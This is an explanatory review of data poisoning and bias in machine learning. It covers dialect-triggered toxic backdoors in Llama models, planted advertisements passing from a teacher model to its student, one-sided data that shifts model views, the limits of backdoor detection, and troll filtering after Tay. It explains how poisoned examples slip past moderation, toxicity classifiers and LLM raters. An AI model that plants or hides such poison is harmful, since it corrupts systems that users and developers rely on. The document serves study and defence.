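A model's overall accuracy doesn't show how its mistakes are divided between groups. Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes about the 2,200 people in the loan example, which gives an overall accuracy of 95.5%. If the error rate is the same in both groups, about 91 of the mistakes concern group A and 9 concern group B. If all 100 concern group B, the model is wrong about half of that group.

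A developer who looked at group B separately would notice such an extreme case. Smaller effects are harder to detect because the group's small size, which makes it easier to harm, also leaves few people to measure. If the test data contains 40 members of group B and the true approval rate is 50%, the measured rate will typically be off by about 8 points by chance, so a 10-point widening of the gap could easily be mistaken for chance variation.

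Some developers can't compare a model's results across groups. Konstantinov and Lampert point out that, for privacy reasons, many systems do not collect demographic data when they make decisions, so a bias could go unnoticed for a long time.

### Can fairness-constrained training resist the attack?

Developers can require a model to be fair during training. The training program then minimises the error while keeping the gap between the groups below a chosen limit. An attacker may still be able to widen the gap despite this limit.

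But the program can only check the condition on the training data, which the attacker has poisoned. Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, studied attacks on models with a limit on the equalized odds difference. The attacked models met the limit on their training data but not on clean test data, and could become more discriminatory than models trained without a limit.

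The limit also gave the attacker a new way to reduce accuracy. Tighter limits made the models more vulnerable, and requiring exact equality led to the largest losses in accuracy. The attack places its records in the smallest group and gives them that group's rarest label. Suppose the data contains only 20 people in group B who repaid their loans, and the attacker adds 20 more whom the model can't classify correctly. An ordinary model can get those 20 wrong without making more mistakes elsewhere. A model that must treat the groups exactly equally now has an error rate of 50% for people in group B who repaid, so it must also get half of the people in group A who repaid wrong. If there are 1,000 of them, the attacker's 20 records cause 500 further mistakes.

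In the more limited of Chang and colleagues' two attacks, the attacker only selected genuine, correctly labelled records, so checking each record for errors would find nothing wrong. Someone who helps decide which loan files go into a dataset could select records this way.

Theoretical results are more favourable to fairness-aware training. Konstantinov and Lampert prove that minimising the error plus a weighted measure of unfairness is nearly optimal. However, their guarantee becomes looser as this weight increases, which agrees with the finding that strict limits are the most dangerous. They also cite research in which fairness constraints cancelled out certain kinds of bias in the data. Such constraints can therefore help against some biases but still make a model more vulnerable to a deliberate attacker, especially when one group is small.

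A developer with more information can get around the theorem, which assumes a single dataset of unknown quality. Konstantinov and Lampert note that even a small set of verified records can help considerably. They mention a fairness-aware method from 2020 that uses such a set, but its tests covered attacks on accuracy, not fairness. Chan and Tong did not test their newer attack on models with fairness constraints.

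### Dialect as a trigger in language models

A chatbot has no approval rate, so researchers look for bias by comparing its answers to different groups. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine, 2025) compared answers to prompts in African American English with answers to the same prompts in Standard American English.

They fine-tuned two small Llama 3.2 models from Meta, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, on about 4,000 or 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers. They added between 4 and 200 poisoned examples, each pairing a prompt in African American English (AAE) with a toxic answer based on one of ten racist stereotypes, to turn the dialect itself into a backdoor trigger. A separate classifier then scored the toxicity of the models' answers, apparently from 0 to 100. The table shows the scores for AAE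 and Standard American English (SAE), with poison rates based on the number of examples.

| Clean examples | Poisoned examples | Poison rate | 1B, AAE | 1B, SAE | 3B, AAE | 3B, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 4,000 | 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 0.8 |
| about 4,000 | 4 | 0.1% | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| about 4,000 | 40 | 1% | 8.0 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| about 4,000 | 200 | 5% | 23.8 | 11.5 | 35.1 | 4.5 |
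| 15,000 | 50 | 0.33% | 1.0 | 0.6 | 16.6 | 0.4 |
| 15,000 | 100 | 0.66% | 4.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 15,000 | 200 | 1.31% | 66.1 | 7.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

At a poison rate of 5%, both models gave much more toxic answers to African American English than to Standard American English. The 1-billion-parameter model also did so at 1.31%. This is good evidence that a few hundred examples can teach a model to respond toxically to a dialect.

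Abbas and colleagues' figures do not support their further conclusion that larger models are more vulnerable. Four of the six poisoned versions of the larger model were less toxic towards African American English than the unpoisoned version. With 200 poisoned examples, the larger model's score was 35.1 in one dataset and 2.4 in the other. The scores have no margins of error, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Results for two other models were also mixed. Mistral 7B's score for African American English rose from 1.0 to between 5.5 and 20, while the score of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model hardly changed until the last setting, where it jumped to 24.

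Toxicity scores can also miss harm, because a polite answer may still assume that the user is unintelligent or a criminal. The researchers therefore asked GPT-4o to look for the ten stereotypes. It found them in 72% of the larger Llama model's answers at a poison rate of 5%. It also found them in answers with very low toxicity scores, which a filter for offensive words would let through.

It is less clear how many of these stereotypes came from the poison. GPT-4o found them in 32% to 42% of the Qwen model's answers, and this share showed no clear trend across poison rates from 0.1% to 5%. The study does not report this figure for the unpoisoned Qwen model, which may have produced many of the same stereotypes. GPT-4o may also have overcounted stereotypes because it had been given a list of them.

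The poisoned models also answered some provocative requests with racial slurs, even though the poisoned examples contained none. The unpoisoned models refused these requests. Abbas and colleagues think the poison weakened the models' safety training. They cite earlier research in which even harmless fine-tuning had this effect, so the poison may not be the only cause.

### From a teacher model to its student

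A planted bias can spread to models whose developers never used the poisoned data. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher", which is much cheaper than developing an equally good small model from scratch. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) tested whether the student also learns the teacher's planted bias.

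Their main teacher was Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and the student was the 2-billion-parameter version. They fine-tuned the teacher on 10,000 examples, 25 of which (0.25%) were poisoned. The poisoned examples made the teacher advertise an invented company when it summarised product reviews. The student then learned from the teacher's answers. The advertisement appeared in 69.4% of the teacher's review summaries and 76.9% of the student's, but never in either model's answers to other tasks.

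Chaudhari and colleagues call this amplification, but over three runs the figures varied by about 10 points for the teacher and 7 for the student, so the difference could be due to chance. Other pairs of models showed increases of 2 to 19 points.

A second experiment, in which the researchers spread 50 poisoned examples over many tasks, gives stronger evidence. On tasks that neither model had seen in training, the teacher inserted the advertisement in 5.6% of its answers and the student in 33.4%. The study does not establish why, but the difference may come from the training data. Only 0.5% of the teacher's examples contained the advertisement. The teacher then put it in about 69% of its answers on the tasks used to train the student, so the student saw it in most of its examples and could easily learn to add it everywhere.

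This study uses "bias" to mean a slant in the answers, not unfair treatment of a social group. In its closest test to a social bias, the slant was toward setting children's poems in the United States when the title gave no location. The teacher did this in 76% of its poems and the student in 89%. Prejudice against a group might pass from teacher to student in the same way, but the researchers did not test this. Like Abbas and colleagues, they used only fairly small models from 2024 or earlier.

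The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, so standard performance tests did not reveal the poison. Inspecting the teacher's training data did not help much either. A filter that removes odd text would have kept the poisoned answers, because they were more predictable to a language model than ordinary answers. A toxicity classifier flagged none of them. Another language model, asked to rate each example for any kind of bias, gave the poisoned examples the same low scores as clean ones. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest giving the rater specific rules for each task, such as that a review summary must not recommend other products, but have not tested this.

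## How does well-formed biased data differ from corrupted data?

Corrupted data is visibly damaged, so a program can often find it by checking one record at a time. Well-formed biased data looks normal, and the problem is in the label, what the text says, or which texts someone chose to include. The planted advertisements that passed from a teacher model to its student were well-formed, so a filter for odd text would have kept them.

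### What each check can detect

Well-formed data can mislead a model in three ways. A normal text can have the wrong label, such as a friendly comment marked toxic. The text itself can be abusive or false. Or someone can select true statements that together give a misleading impression. The table shows what common checks normally catch.

| Check | Corrupted data | Normal text, wrong label | Abusive or false text | True but selected statements |
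|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Often | No | No | No |
| Language | Often | No | No | No |
| Fluency | Usually | No | Rarely | No |
| Duplication | Only copies | Only copies | Only copies | Only copies |
| Plausibility of the label | Random labels | Often | Not if the label is right | No |
| Truth | Does not apply | No | False text only | No |
| Balance across the dataset | Rarely | If the errors cluster | If one view dominates | Sometimes |

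A collection of true statements can be biased because of what it leaves out. A reviewer who reads 50 accurate statements in favour of a food supplement will find nothing to delete. To notice the bias, the reviewer needs some idea of what a balanced collection would contain.

Abusive text is easier to recognise, but many filters do not check for it. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) tested filters that keep web pages resembling good writing. A filter modelled on Wikipedia removed 15% of sentences but kept about 90% of those that word lists or toxicity classifiers had flagged as harmful. A filter modelled on pages popular with Reddit users removed 45% of sentences but kept 69% of the harmful ones. In both cases, deleting the same number of sentences at random would have removed more of the harmful ones.

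### Why gibberish does little damage

Corrupted data is easy to find, and small amounts of it seem to do little harm. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, trained small language models of a 2019 design on web text mixed with random tokens. The models' average error in predicting the next token of normal text rose by 0.2% when 5% of the data was random, and by about 1% when 20% was. A simple classifier built on the model averaged 71.2% accuracy on four text-classification tasks without the noise and 71.3% with 20% noise.

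Some forms of random noise were harmful. When the random tokens came mostly from a narrow part of the vocabulary, the same average fell to 69.8%.

Ru and colleagues explain the small effect by assuming that random and normal text never overlap. Gibberish almost never precedes normal text, so what a model learns about continuing gibberish has little influence on its other predictions. But a slanted comment begins like any other comment on its subject, so a model can apply what it learned from it to ordinary text.

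### Misleading a model with defensible statements

In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, on sets of 50 to 200 questions and answers. One set contained 50 pieces of advice and marketing copy for food supplements. Research supported every claim and every dose was within the studied range, but the answers emphasised whatever favoured the product. The set passed OpenAI's moderation screening.

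The trained model pushed back less against users' dangerous delusions, with its score for doing so falling from 0.74 to 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one case it endorsed a user's decision to stop taking antipsychotic medication. The training data combined selected facts with a confident sales voice, so the selection may not be the only cause.

Two other sets, one right-leaning and one left-leaning, contained answers to the same 200 economics questions, written in dry academic prose that named no parties or politicians. These answers were defensible opinions more than established facts. On unrelated subjects such as criminal justice and the environment, the models' answers moved an average of 0.19 to the right or 0.17 to the left, again on a scale from 0 to 1. Their scores on a mathematics test stayed within one percentage point of the original model's.

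The researchers also wrote a balanced set of answers, but the model trained on it still ended up to the right of the original GPT-4.1. A check for balance needs a neutral reference point, and this result suggests that the neutral point may differ between people and models.

The effect varies between models. In Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the shifts were only 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. In GPT-4.1, mixing in an equal amount of ordinary training data reduced the shifts. About half of the leftward shift remained, and the rightward shift was still significant on only two of ten subjects.

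*Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) used text that looks benign to plant stereotypes in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The share of the model's answers about social class that GPT-4o judged biased rose from 18.8% to 80.4%, while scores on three tests of reasoning and coding typically changed by no more than 0.1 points.

Fact-checking does not catch biased text if its facts are accurate. In *Epistemic Bias Injection*, Wu and Saxena (2025) planted accurate but one-sided passages among the documents that a system fetches before answering a question, and the answers shifted towards the favoured side. Existing defences were largely ineffective. Their defence scores passages on the same question from opposing to supporting and filters out those that skew the mix, which reduced the bias in the answers by a factor of 2.5 to 8.6. The passages affected the model only while it was answering,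 so the experiment tests the filters but not what a model would learn from training on such text.

### Random and aimed label errors

The difference between carelessness and attack is easiest to calculate for wrong labels. Suppose 1,000 of a dataset's 100,000 comments are in one dialect, and 100 of those are toxic. If careless annotators flip 2% of all labels at random, about 18 of the dialect's 900 harmless comments will be labeled toxic, and about 2 of its 100 toxic comments will be labeled harmless. The share of the dialect's comments labeled toxic rises from 10% to about 11.6%.

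In general, if the true share is $p$ and annotators flip a fraction $\eta$ of labels at random, the new share $p'$ satisfies

$$p'-\tfrac12=(1-2\eta)\left(p-\tfrac12\right).$$

Random flips move the share towards one half but cannot push it past that as long as the flip rate $\eta$ is below 50%. Even if annotators randomly flipped 40% of the labels, the dialect's toxic share would be 42%, and "harmless" would still be the best guess for a comment in the dialect.

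An attacker needs far fewer flips. Suppose they flip 500 labels, a quarter of the number that the careless annotators got wrong and 0.5% of all labels. If all 500 are on the dialect's harmless comments, the share of the dialect's comments labeled toxic rises to 600 out of 1,000, or 60%. A classifier given only a comment's dialect would then be most accurate if it labeled every comment in that dialect "toxic".

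This classifier would be wrong about 900 of the dialect's comments instead of 100, but its overall accuracy would fall by only 0.8 percentage points. If the developer's test data contained the same false labels, the measured fall would be 0.3 points, because 600 of the labels would agree with the new guess. A real classifier also uses the words in each comment, so it would probably reverse fewer of its guesses.

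*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) classifies label errors by what their rate depends on. In the simplest model the rate is constant, while in others it depends on the text, the true label or the region of the data. The attacker's error rate is only 0.5% on average but 56% among the dialect's harmless comments, so most of those comments are mislabeled. *Fair-OBNC* (2024) calls such errors group-dependent and links them to discrimination. Group-dependent errors have received little attention in research on spurious correlations. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) describes the problem as previously overlooked and introduces a test with error rates of up to 60% in small subgroups.

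### The limit for malicious data

With enough data, a learning method can overcome random label errors. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that many efficient methods can be adapted to reach any desired accuracy as long as the rate of random flips stays clearly below one half. More data does not have the same effect against an attacker. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved that no method can guarantee an error below $\varepsilon$ once the share of malicious examples reaches

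$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

For an error below 10%, the malicious share must be under 9.1%. For an error below 1%, it must be under 0.99%.

A small example shows where the formula comes from. Suppose a developer knows that one of two new slang words, A and B, is an insult, but not which one. The insult is A. The genuine data contains 1,000 toxic comments, 100 of them containing A, and 1,000 harmless comments, 100 of them containing B. An attacker adds 100 comments containing B, labelled "toxic", and 100 comments containing A, labelled "harmless".

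Each word now appears 100 times with each label. If B had been the insult, an attacker could have produced the same dataset, so a developer can't tell from the data which word is the insult. A developer who guesses wrong will misclassify 10% of toxic comments and 10% of harmless ones. The attacker supplied 200 of 2,200 examples, or 9.1%, which is 0.1/1.1. Every added comment is an ordinary sentence with a wrong label, so checks of format and fluency would not flag any of them.

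Kearns and Li's proof has the same structure, and it covers almost any learning problem where the developer doesn't know the right rule in advance. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* notes that the limit holds for any sample size. Kearns and Li also show that a developer can come close to the limit. If the malicious share is below $\varepsilon/4$ and the number of possible rules is finite, the developer can reach the desired accuracy by choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples in a large sample, but finding that rule may take an impractical amount of computing time.

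The attacker in this theorem knows the correct rule and can follow every step of the learning method, which is more than a real attacker would normally know. But the theorem concerns the error over all toxic or all harmless comments. The error can be much higher for a small group, as it is for the dialect in the example above.

### Can a defender tell a trigger from an ordinary feature?

In classical statistics, a defender can often detect planted data by its unusual patterns because they know roughly what clean data looks like. If measurements should follow a bell curve, for instance, points far outside it are suspect. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that nobody has a comparable description of photographs, so a pattern in a few hundred pictures could be a planted trigger or a rare feature.

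To demonstrate this, the researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. A cat in a hat is a plausible picture, and "cat" is the right label for it. After training, adding a hat to pictures of other things made the model more likely to classify them as cats. The experiment shows that such an attack is possible, but the text gives no success rate. The tennis ball in unmodified ImageNet is the reverse case.

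Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) give a mathematical version of the argument in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. They consider a detector that sees the training data and knows exactly how clean data is distributed. If the number of possible examples is infinite, every such detector does no better than chance against some attack. If the number is finite, a large enough dataset makes detection possible in principle. But even for images as small as those in CIFAR-10, the number of training examples required by their formula has about 3,700 digits.

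An exception to the theorem is that detection is possible if clean and poisoned examples never overlap. Ru and colleagues also assume this about gibberish, so the property that makes corrupted data fairly harmless also makes it detectable. Well-formed poison can overlap with clean data, so the exception may not apply to it.

Defences against such poison therefore rely on assumptions. Khaddaj and colleagues describe four kinds and how each can fail.

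Some defences assume that poisoned examples form a separate cluster in the model's internal representation of the data. An attacker who expects this can design examples that blend in. In tests, one clustering defence failed even against a simple attack that used wrong labels. The model's accuracy on pictures with the attacker's trigger was 19.7% with the defence and 19.9% without it.

Other defences make assumptions about the trigger's form, for example that it changes the picture only slightly. The hats violate this assumption without looking suspicious.

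A defence can also assume that poisoned examples do not help a model classify clean ones. This is reasonable if the attacker has changed the labels, because a model learns nothing useful about cats from a picture of a dog labelled "cat". But in a clean-label attack, the poisoned examples can help. One defence based on this assumption raised accuracy on pictures with the trigger from 20% to 86% in an attack with wrong labels, but only from 52% to 71% in one clean-label attack.

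The remaining assumption is that each feature a model needs appears in more examples than the attacker can poison. A developer can then combine several models to guarantee the result against a fixed number of poisoned examples. But many useful features are rare, so to keep the model accurate, the developer must accept a guarantee that covers only a few poisoned examples.

Detection can still work if its assumptions hold for the particular dataset or attacker. Khaddaj and colleagues themselves built a detector on the assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Pichler and colleagues also say that detection can work in specific situations, but they criticise almost all studies of defences for testing only models with backdoors and not reporting how often a defence raises a false alarm about a clean one.

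Both arguments also concern only the contents of the examples, not their provenance. If one new account had uploaded every picture of a cat in a hat during the same week, a developer would have good reason to investigate, even if the pictures looked natural. An attacker could spread the uploads over many accounts, but that takes more work.

### The same sentence from a bigot and a saboteur

Data poisoning is deliberate by definition, but a reader cannot tell from a text alone why its author wrote it. A sincere bigot and a saboteur can write the same sentence, and a model will learn the same thing from it in either case.

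The datasets that Graham and colleagues built show how hard it is to judge intent. One contains 50 answers to workplace questions on topics such as hiring and performance reviews. The answers present individual complaints as structural problems. A company could assemble this dataset in good faith, and an attacker could submit an identical file. Training GPT-4.1 on this dataset moved it to the left on unrelated subjects, about 90% as far as training on the left-leaning economics answers did.

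A filter therefore needs a stated policy on which content to remove, whoever wrote it. Different policies can remove very different content. Stranisci and Hardmeier compared two word lists that developers could use to filter data. One mostly matched words about sex and pornography. The other's most frequent matches included "slave" and "blacks", but also the harmless phrase "married to". Toxicity classifiers disagreed too, and one flagged only 36% of the sentences that another flagged. Stranisci and Hardmeier also reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent ones describe their filters only in very general terms, so outsiders often can't tell what the policy is.

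The case for removing abusive text is that a model learns from it whatever the author's motives. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) tested removal on a small training collection in which 3.4% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing them significantly reduced the model's bias and slightly harmed its performance. Removing the same number of harmless sentences harmed performance equally but reduced bias less, so the drop in bias did not come merely from having less data.

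The argument for keeping abusive text in training data is that it records how people speak, and a model trained on little of it may be worse at recognising abuse. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean text plus varying amounts from 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Models trained on more 4chan text were better at detecting toxicity, but their own writing was more toxic.

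The researchers then adjusted the models' internal activity to make their writing less toxic. This worked better on models trained on some 4chan text, and up to a point these models became less toxic than the one trained only on clean text. The largest share of 4chan text they tried was 25%, which they do not recommend.

According to both studies, abusive text makes an untreated model worse, but only one relies on a later repair. Li and colleagues also chose their toxic text from a known source and controlled the amount, which a developer can't do with text from trolls.

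Rewriting harmful data is only a partial solution. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) used a language model to rewrite 100,000 pairs of 4chan messages, removing the abuse while keeping any useful knowledge. The rewritten pairs scored as less toxic than conversations the same model generated from scratch. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, however, rewriting reduced bias surprisingly little, perhaps because the rewriting model added biases of its own. A false claim in natural-sounding language may also survive rewriting.

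Developers can make different decisions for different uses. They can keep abusive text in an archive for linguists, or use it with correct labels to train a moderation filter, and still leave it out of the data they use to teach a chatbot how to write.

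## What do trolls teach a system that learns from its users, and can they be filtered out?

When a system learns from its users, trolls can supply training data simply by using it. The best-known example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took offline within a day because of its racist and sexist posts. Ingram (2016) reported in Fortune that Tay had denied the Holocaust and used offensive terms for a prominent game developer. Much of what happened has a simpler explanation than the popular story that trolls taught Tay to write like this.

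### What is known about Tay

Microsoft built Tay to imitate a young American woman. On launch day, Fortune (2016) repeated the company's statements that Tay would get smarter as more people talked to it, and that it would record conversations to tailor its replies to each user. In its first statement about the offensive posts, Microsoft said, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." Microsoft did not explain in either announcement how Tay learned, or whether a conversation with one person changed its replies to everyone else.

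The company soon put more emphasis on the users. A spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. On 25 March Peter Lee, a vice president at Microsoft Research, apologised and wrote that the attackers had exploited a vulnerability the company had overlooked, but he did not say what it was.

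Users discovered that Tay would repeat any message if they told it to "repeat after me". The Verge searched Tay's 96,000-plus tweets and concluded that many of the nastiest were such copies (the report is archived in the AI Incident Database). Copying on command requires no learning, but other offensive replies, including one denying the Holocaust, were not copies. Tay may have learned these from trolls or from the public data Microsoft used to train it before the launch.

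MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, gives the popular account, in which trolls used the repeat command to skew Tay's training data until Tay produced abusive language unprompted in conversations with innocent users. A later article on a Microsoft website also calls Tay an early example of data poisoning, although the attack it describes is making Tay repeat messages. Microsoft has never published the records that would show whether the repeated messages changed Tay's later replies. Tay is therefore poor evidence that trolls can poison a public chatbot, though it is good evidence that they will attack one within hours.

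### Messages to BlenderBot 3

Meta took more precautions with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot it opened to adults in the United States in 2022. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *BlenderBot 3*, cite Tay as an example of what adversarial users can do. They planned to improve the chatbot with data from its conversations in large batches instead of live, which gives a developer time to filter the data before the model learns from it.

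In a companion study, *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers judged a subset of the messages that people sent to BlenderBot 3. They rated 31% of the messages as poor, for example because they were off topic, nonsensical or rude. Of the poor messages, 42% were rude or inappropriate, which is about 13% of all the messages judged.

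Neither figure measures the share of trolls, because someone who is bored or confused can send a poor message, and someone who insults a chatbot may not want to influence its training. Trolls may also be more common in some places than others. Xiaoice, an older Microsoft chatbot, had talked with 15 million people in China by the time Tay launched, apparently without a comparable incident. Ju and colleagues warn that how trolls behave and how best to filter them are both likely to vary between deployments.

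### An experiment with simulated trolls

Real users do not reveal their intentions, so Ju and colleagues also built a test called SafetyMix, in which they knew who the trolls were. The task is to train a classifier to mark chat messages as safe or unsafe, using data from simulated users who each supply about ten labeled messages.

The messages are real and come from a pool of 30,000 that crowdworkers wrote for an earlier project. Half are ordinary messages. The crowdworkers tried to make the other half hard to classify, for example by being abusive without swearing.

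The researchers describe each type of user by a matrix of probabilities. With one row for messages that are truly safe and one for messages that are truly unsafe, it looks like this:

$$P=\begin{bmatrix}P(\text{labelled safe}\mid\text{safe}) & P(\text{labelled unsafe}\mid\text{safe})\\ P(\text{labelled safe}\mid\text{unsafe}) & P(\text{labelled unsafe}\mid\text{unsafe})\end{bmatrix}$$

A helper labels everything correctly. An ordinary troll in the main experiments gives the wrong label 80% of the time:

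$$P_{\text{helper}}=\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix}\qquad P_{\text{troll}}=\begin{bmatrix}0.2&0.8\\0.8&0.2\end{bmatrix}$$

Each row adds up to 1, so the two probabilities of a correct label determine the matrix. The table gives both probabilities for all seven types of user.

| User | Messages | Safe messages labelled correctly | Unsafe messages labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helper | Ordinary | 100% | 100% |
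| Ordinary troll | Ordinary | 20% | 20% |
| Master troll | Hard to classify | 20% | 20% |
| Lazy troll | Ordinary | 60% | 60% |
| Safe troll | Both kinds | 100% | 0% |
| Unsafe troll | Both kinds | 0% | 100% |
| Gaslight troll | Hard to classify, all unsafe | None sent | 0% |

The lazy troll picks 80% of its labels at random, as a careless helper also might, and half of those are right by chance.

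In each experiment, half of the users were helpers and half were trolls of a single type. Ju and colleagues trained their classifier on only 200 messages because a larger set would have made the task too easy. They used another 24 messages to decide when to stop training. The classifier had 128 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

They tested the trained classifier on 1,000 correctly labelled ordinary messages, 900 safe and 100 unsafe. The error rate weights both classes equally, so classifying every message as safe would give a 50% error rate, no better than guessing.

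### How the filters work

Most of the filters compare each user's label with the prediction of a model that has not seen that label. Removal by example does this in five steps:

1. Divide the training messages into several equal parts.
2. Set one part aside, train a model on the others and use it to predict the labels in the part set aside. Repeat this until every message has a prediction.
3. Delete every message whose label disagrees with its prediction.
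4. Train a model on the remaining messages and use it to clean the 24 validation messages in the same way.
5. Train the final classifier on everything that is left.

The model must not see the label beforehand, or it could memorise a troll's wrong label and then reproduce it. A variant of this filter reverses the suspicious labels in step 3 instead of deleting the messages.

Soft bootstrapping, an older method, keeps every example but replaces each label during training with a weighted average of the label and the model's current prediction. For example, if a user labels a message unsafe (1), the model gives it a 30% probability of being unsafe, and the label has a weight of 0.8, then the training target is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86.

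Removal by user starts with the same predictions as removal by example but counts the disagreements for each user. If their share exceeds a threshold, the filter deletes everything from that user.

A small calculation shows why counting by user can help. Suppose the model's predictions are right 70% of the time. Removal by example would then catch 70% of wrong labels but also delete 30% of correct ones. A helper disagrees with the model on 30% of messages, and an ordinary troll on 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%. If each user has sent ten messages and the filter removes everyone who disagrees on at least half of them, it catches 87% of the trolls and removes only 15% of the helpers. (The calculation treats the model's mistakes as independent of each other.)

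The combined filter first removes the users with too many disagreements. It then checks each remaining message and deletes it if its label disagrees with the prediction. This catches some wrong labels from trolls who escaped the first step.

The last filter gives each message a score that depends on both the message and its sender:

$$\text{score}=a\,f+(1-a)\,g$$

Here $f$ is the trust in the message, the probability the model assigns to the label the user chose, and $g$ is the mean of $f$ over the user's other messages. The developer chooses $a$, which is 1 if only the message should count and 0 if only the user's other messages should. The filter deletes messages whose score falls below a threshold.

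For example, suppose a user marks a message as safe and the model gives it a 45% probability of being safe, so $f=0.45$. Suppose also that $a=0.5$ and the threshold is 0.5. If the user's other messages have a mean trust of 0.2, the score is 0.33 and the filter deletes the message. If their mean trust is 0.9, the score is 0.68 and the filter keeps it.

### How well the filters work

The table gives the final classifier's error rate for each filter and type of troll, averaged over five or ten runs. "Perfect removal" means the researchers used their knowledge of the simulation to delete exactly the bad data.

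| Filter | No trolls | Ordinary | Master | Safe | Unsafe | Lazy | Gaslight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect removal | 4% | 8% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 6% | 5% |
| None | 4% | 31% | 29% | 21% | 22% | 16% | 21% |
| Reversing labels by example | 6% | 23% | 20% | 18% | 17% | 11% | 29% |
| Removal by example | 5% | 19% | 18% | 20% | 21% | 8% | 31% |
| Soft bootstrapping | 4% | 24% | 28% | 16% | 19% | 19% | 21% |
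| Removal by user | 6% | 23% | 23% | 20% | 21% | 13% | 38% |
| Combined | 5% | 12% | 11% | 10% | 10% | 8% | 28% |
| Soft score | 4% | 15% | 14% | 17% | 21% | 9% | 30% |

Ordinary trolls raised the error rate from 4% to 31%. Removal by example reduced it to 19%, and the combined filter reduced it to 12%. Even perfect removal left the error rate at 8%, because the classifier then had fewer messages to learn from. The combined filter achieved 19 of the 23 percentage points of reduction that perfect removal did. It was also the best filter against master, safe and unsafe trolls, and tied for best against lazy ones.

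It achieved this despite deleting a lot of good data. Against ordinary trolls, its recall was 83% and its precision 54%. About 80 of the 200 labels were wrong, so it must have deleted roughly 66 messages with wrong labels and 57 with correct ones. In this experiment, wrong labels evidently did more harm than a shortage of data. With no trolls, the combined filter raised the error rate by only one percentage point.

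Removal by user did worse than removal by example against ordinary trolls, which is surprising given the calculation above. Ju and colleagues explain that deleting a whole user is too severe because a fifth of an ordinary troll's labels are correct, but their figures don't quite fit this explanation. Removal by user found about as many of the wrong labels (69% against 68%) with better precision (67% against 57%), so it should have deleted fewer good messages. With only about 20 users, one wrong decision affects a twentieth of the data, so a few bad runs may have pulled the average down.

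The filters also depend on correct labels outnumbering wrong ones. Half of the users were trolls, but they still gave some correct labels, so 60% of all labels were right. When half of the labels are wrong, they contain no information about which half is correct, and Ju and colleagues found that the unfiltered classifier then did no better than chance.

### Why disguised abuse marked "safe" gets through

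Every filter failed against gaslight trolls, who send only disguised abuse and mark all of it as safe. The error rate was 21% without a filter. Soft bootstrapping left it unchanged, and the other filters raised it to between 28% and 38%.

The helpers in SafetyMix send only ordinary messages, so all the disguised abuse in the training data comes from the trolls, who label it "safe". A model trained on this data learns to classify such messages as safe, so its predictions match the trolls' labels and the filter keeps their messages. If disguised insults really were harmless, honest users could have produced the same data. As in Kearns and Li's theorem on malicious examples, nothing in the data distinguishes the two cases.

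The filter can make things worse. Gaslight trolls add many messages marked safe and none marked unsafe, which probably makes the model more likely to predict "safe" for everything. It then predicts "safe" for insults that helpers correctly marked unsafe, and the filter deletes the helpers' messages. The results for removal by example fit this explanation. It found only 12% of the trolls' messages, and 71% of the messages it deleted were good.

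Removal by user found 63% of the trolls' messages and deleted no good ones, yet it led to the highest error rate, 38%. Ju and colleagues do not discuss this contradiction.

A model trained on other data can recognise abuse that these filters miss. Ju and colleagues tested this on 527 real messages from 81 conversations with BlenderBot 3. Three crowdworkers judged whether each message was a good response, and the researchers used the majority verdict. The writers had not labelled their own messages, so the researchers treated every message as marked "safe", as if it came from a gaslight troll.

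The researchers used an existing safety classifier to judge the messages. The classifier had been trained on Wikipedia comments and on the correctly labelled originals of the SafetyMix messages, including the disguised abuse. Combining its score for a message with its average score for the same user's other messages identified poor messages better than using the message's score alone. This supports judging users as well as messages, but the researchers did not train a chatbot on the filtered data. They also left open whether errors would build up if a developer repeatedly filtered the data and retrained the model.

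### New accounts

A filter that evaluates users needs several messages from each one. The table repeats the earlier calculation for accounts with different numbers of messages. As before, the filter removes every account that disagrees with the model on at least half of its messages.

| Messages per account | Trolls removed | Helpers removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 30% |
| 3 | 68% | 22% |
| 10 | 87% | 15% |
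| 30 | 94% | 2% |

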